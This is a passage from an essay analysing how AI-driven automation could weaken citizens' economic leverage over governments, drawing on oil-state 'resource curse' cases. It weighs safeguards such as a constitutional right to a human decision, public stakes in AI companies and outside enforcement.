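Citizens of most oil autocracies had few effective rights to lose, whereas the United States has a long-established constitution and a broad tax base. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year. Some of that was tax on investment income, but the government depends on people who work.

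The tax base would not survive full automation. Norway could keep taxing wages after it found oil because Norwegians still earned them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labor taxes, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much the taxable labor base responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5 and workers earn 60 percent of income, the maximum is about 46 percent of GDP. It falls to 9.5 percent when workers earn 10 percent of income, and to 1 percent when they earn 1 percent.

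Capital may be hard to tax as well. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits, wages and purchases. If the family converts the factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm for its own household, no sales or wages are left to tax. The government would then need the cooperation of wealthy owners more than ever, but it would need almost no one else's.

Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process.) Only final users would pay it, in the country where they use the AI, so even countries without AI companies could collect it. The tax might raise plenty of money, but it would give people little leverage because it would reach the treasury through companies, like the Gulf's value-added tax. If most people lived on a basic income, they would also be paying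 the tax with money the government had just given them.

Irwin and colleagues support their case with the mistaken claim that most citizens of the rentier states Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Poverty has been widespread in Venezuela, but the World Bank classifies Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries, and Oman cut child mortality faster than almost any other country. Frankel (2026), in *Is a Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, describes the economic resource curse more carefully, writing that many oil-rich countries in the Middle East and Africa are less prosperous than some East Asian economies with few resources. The error matters because Saudis and Omanis lack political rights even though most of them are not destitute. After automation, a government could likewise prevent poverty and still leave people unable to challenge it.

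This also limits the most hopeful reply to Drago and Laine, which is that automation would make it so cheap to look after people that a few generous billionaires or officials might be enough to keep everyone comfortable. However cheap food and medicine become, a ruler can still lose office in an honest election, and so still has a reason not to hold one.

Other critics doubt the resource curse itself, and the statistical disputes give them some reason to. In *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997), Terry Lynn Karl takes a middle position, arguing that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions unless the state was already strong before the revenue arrived. That exception favors old democracies. Loss aversion may also lead people to defend rights they already have, though it did little to protect Kuwait's parliament in 2024.

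Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person having economic leverage. No established democracy's citizens have ever lost that leverage completely, so even Norway's success is weak evidence about what would happen if they did.

### A right to a human decision

Suppose a democracy amends its constitution before automation is complete. Under the amendment, nobody may lose a welfare benefit or be convicted of a crime unless a human heard the case and was free to decide it either way. Changing this rule requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Twenty years later, machines do nearly all the work, and the government has software that can decide either kind of case in seconds.

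Saving money would be a minor reason for a government to replace officials with software. If officials decide 10 million cases a year at $100 each, they cost $1 billion, or 0.1% of a $1 trillion budget. Gaining more control over the decisions would be a stronger reason. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which examines how people, states, companies and AI systems restrain one another, includes jury nullification among people's checks on the state. In jury nullification, jurors acquit someone they believe is guilty because they think the law or the prosecution is unjust. Software that applies the law exactly as the government wrote it would never do this. A right to a human decision therefore keeps some people inside the state who can refuse to go along with it.

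The government would also have reasonable arguments. Human judges are slow and inconsistent, and some are prejudiced. If the software made fewer mistakes, many people would prefer it, and a sensible version of the right would let them choose it.

People who live on benefits pay little tax, so many holders of this right already have no economic leverage, but they can still win legal challenges. From 2016 Australia's government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to claim welfare debts from more than 400,000 people. Legal aid lawyers brought a test case, and the government conceded in 2019 that the calculation was unlawful and later repaid the money. The claimants succeeded because they had lawyers, independent judges and a critical press, in a country where most voters still worked. Nobody knows whether those institutions would protect claimants equally well if most voters were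 claimants.

Suppose the government first tries open suspension, as Kuwait's emir did, and blames a backlog of cases. Claimants and defendants would lose, and so would the officials and judges who decide their cases. If these officials went on strike, the machines would only take over the cases sooner. Voters could punish the government if it still held honest elections, and people should find it easier to act together because everyone could see the breach. Suspension is therefore risky if the government can still lose office and fairly safe otherwise.

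An amendment would be safer. Qatar's emir needed only three weeks to end national legislative elections lawfully, and a government could make an amendment more attractive by pairing it with a larger basic income. The people who would lose most are those who will later face a charge or a benefit cut, and most of them don't know it yet, so they have little reason to organize. The strongest opponents would probably be lawyers' associations, civil liberties groups and opposition parties, which could campaign against the amendment but could not reduce the treasury's revenue.

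After a cyberattack, a government might give software a ninety-day emergency power to order detentions, then renew that power repeatedly, as Brunei's sultans have renewed their own emergency powers since 1962. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends clauses that automatically end emergency AI systems, and independent boards that can revoke permission to use them. An automatic shutdown could be stronger than an ordinary legal deadline. Kuwait's constitution required an election within two months, but nobody could make the emir hold one. Software that stopped working on a fixed date would not need anyone to enforce the deadline, as long as the government could not change the date on its own.

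A long emergency would also erode human skills. Carvalho argues that people stop learning skills once machines outperform them, and lose the teachers and colleagues they would have learned from. After ten years of automated decisions, a country might have few people left who could judge a case, and too few to exercise the right even if a court restored it.

Outright repeal is easiest if the details are in ordinary law, as Chad's oil revenue rules were. The legislature could leave the constitutional article alone, repeal the law that funds human tribunals and let the wait for a hearing grow to five years. Claimants who needed money for rent would then accept the machine's decision. A constitutional court might order the legislature to pay, but Alaska's highest court left the oil dividend to the annual budget even though a statute set the amount. Or a new law could count a click of approval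 as a human decision, even if the official approves 600 cases in an eight-hour day and has only 48 seconds for each.

The government could also narrow who is covered, perhaps excluding foreigners first, then people it suspects of fraud and those with a previous conviction. Everyone else would keep the full right and might even get faster hearings, so they would have as little reason to object as the Kuwaitis who kept their citizenship. Those who lost it would be few, unpopular and perhaps unable to vote. A foreign government might protest on behalf of its own citizens, as the Philippines did over domestic workers in Kuwait. Narrowing would probably provoke the least opposition of any method because each step harms only a group that most people don't expect to join.

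### Early adoption and organized holders

Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so, and the same reasoning applies to rights. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), which builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, counts both the vote and constitutional social rights among the institutions that make an elite's concessions credible. One of its examples is Otto von Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

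These institutions have generally lasted in countries whose rulers still needed workers and soldiers. If automation ends that need permanently, later crises will not help preserve a constitution adopted early. Chad passed its revenue law before the oil flowed, and the law still did not survive, whereas Botswana's constitution has lasted even though it was new when the diamonds came. Early adoption seems to help mainly by giving people time to use a right, and to build organizations around it, before anyone tries to take it away.

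Chilton and Versteeg's research suggests giving rights to organizations as well as individuals. Unions would have no labor to withhold, but churches, parties, bar associations and groups of benefit claimants could still bring cases and gather crowds. Surveillance might make this harder. The constitution could let such groups sue on behalf of anyone who had not received a decision from a human, so that claimants would not have to sue alone.

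*AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, an earlier version of the comparison, proposes making AI available to everyone. Access could help people find one another, understand a benefit decision and prepare an appeal, but it would not make the government need them.

Carvalho suggests filling some seats in the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens did for many public offices. A wealthy donor could not choose in advance who would fill those seats. Jurors chosen by lot could also decide criminal cases under the right to a human decision, which would spread the power to refuse among many ordinary people. But these bodies would still need someone to enforce their decisions, and Kuwait's National Assembly had no one to enforce its own.

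### A public stake in AI income

Several politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a 50 percent public stake in major AI companies (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). In one survey, 69 percent of Americans supported making the companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne calls for a national AI dividend fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

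Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values Sanders's fund at $7 trillion but argues that AI companies are too different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds for the model to work. If the fund followed Norway's guideline and spent 3 percent a year, that would be $210 billion, or about $600 for each American. The fund would have to grow enormously along with the AI economy before people could live on the payments.

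*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. The record of oil states gives a reason for caution, because a fund that sends AI profits to the treasury makes the government more like a rentier state. The government could then fund itself with less money from taxpayers of any kind.

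Giving shares directly to people avoids part of this problem. Growiec and colleagues conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are universal basic capital, in which everyone owns some of the machines, and a basic income that rises with capital income and draws on capital taxes. Ownership is very unequal now. They cite an estimate that American stock ownership scores above 0.9 on the Gini index, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites research showing that Britain's highest earners also hold the most wealth, so they stand to gain from rising returns even if AI affects their jobs.

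Small shareholders could not stop the machines by withholding anything, and a government could cancel their shares with a few changes to a database. Their main protection would be their numbers, because a cut to everyone's dividend harms everyone on the same day, which makes it harder for a ruler to divide people. Alaskans had that advantage and still lost much of their dividend, while a constitutional amendment protected the principal of the state's Permanent Fund. A public stake would probably last longer if the constitution protected both the shares and the payments.

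### Enforcement from outside

Alaska's civil rights are secure largely because a much larger government protects them. A small country in an automated economy might have similar protection if it belonged to a union of states with a strong court, or if foreign suppliers could cut off its chips and AI services when it broke its constitution. Such a cutoff could be much more serious than the World Bank's freeze on Chad's account, since it could stop most of the economy.

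Carvalho wants democracies to develop their own AI so that American companies cannot dominate them. This would protect a country from foreign coercion but also remove one of the few ways outsiders could restrain its rulers. The choice depends on whether its people have more to fear from foreign companies or their own government.

No outside court or supplier could easily discipline the United States or China. In the United States, the nearest equivalent to such a check is the division of power between federal and state governments, among courts and legislatures, and among companies that do not trust one another. A right to a human decision would be safer there if several of these bodies had to approve any change to the software and none of them alone controlled the machines that enforce the law.
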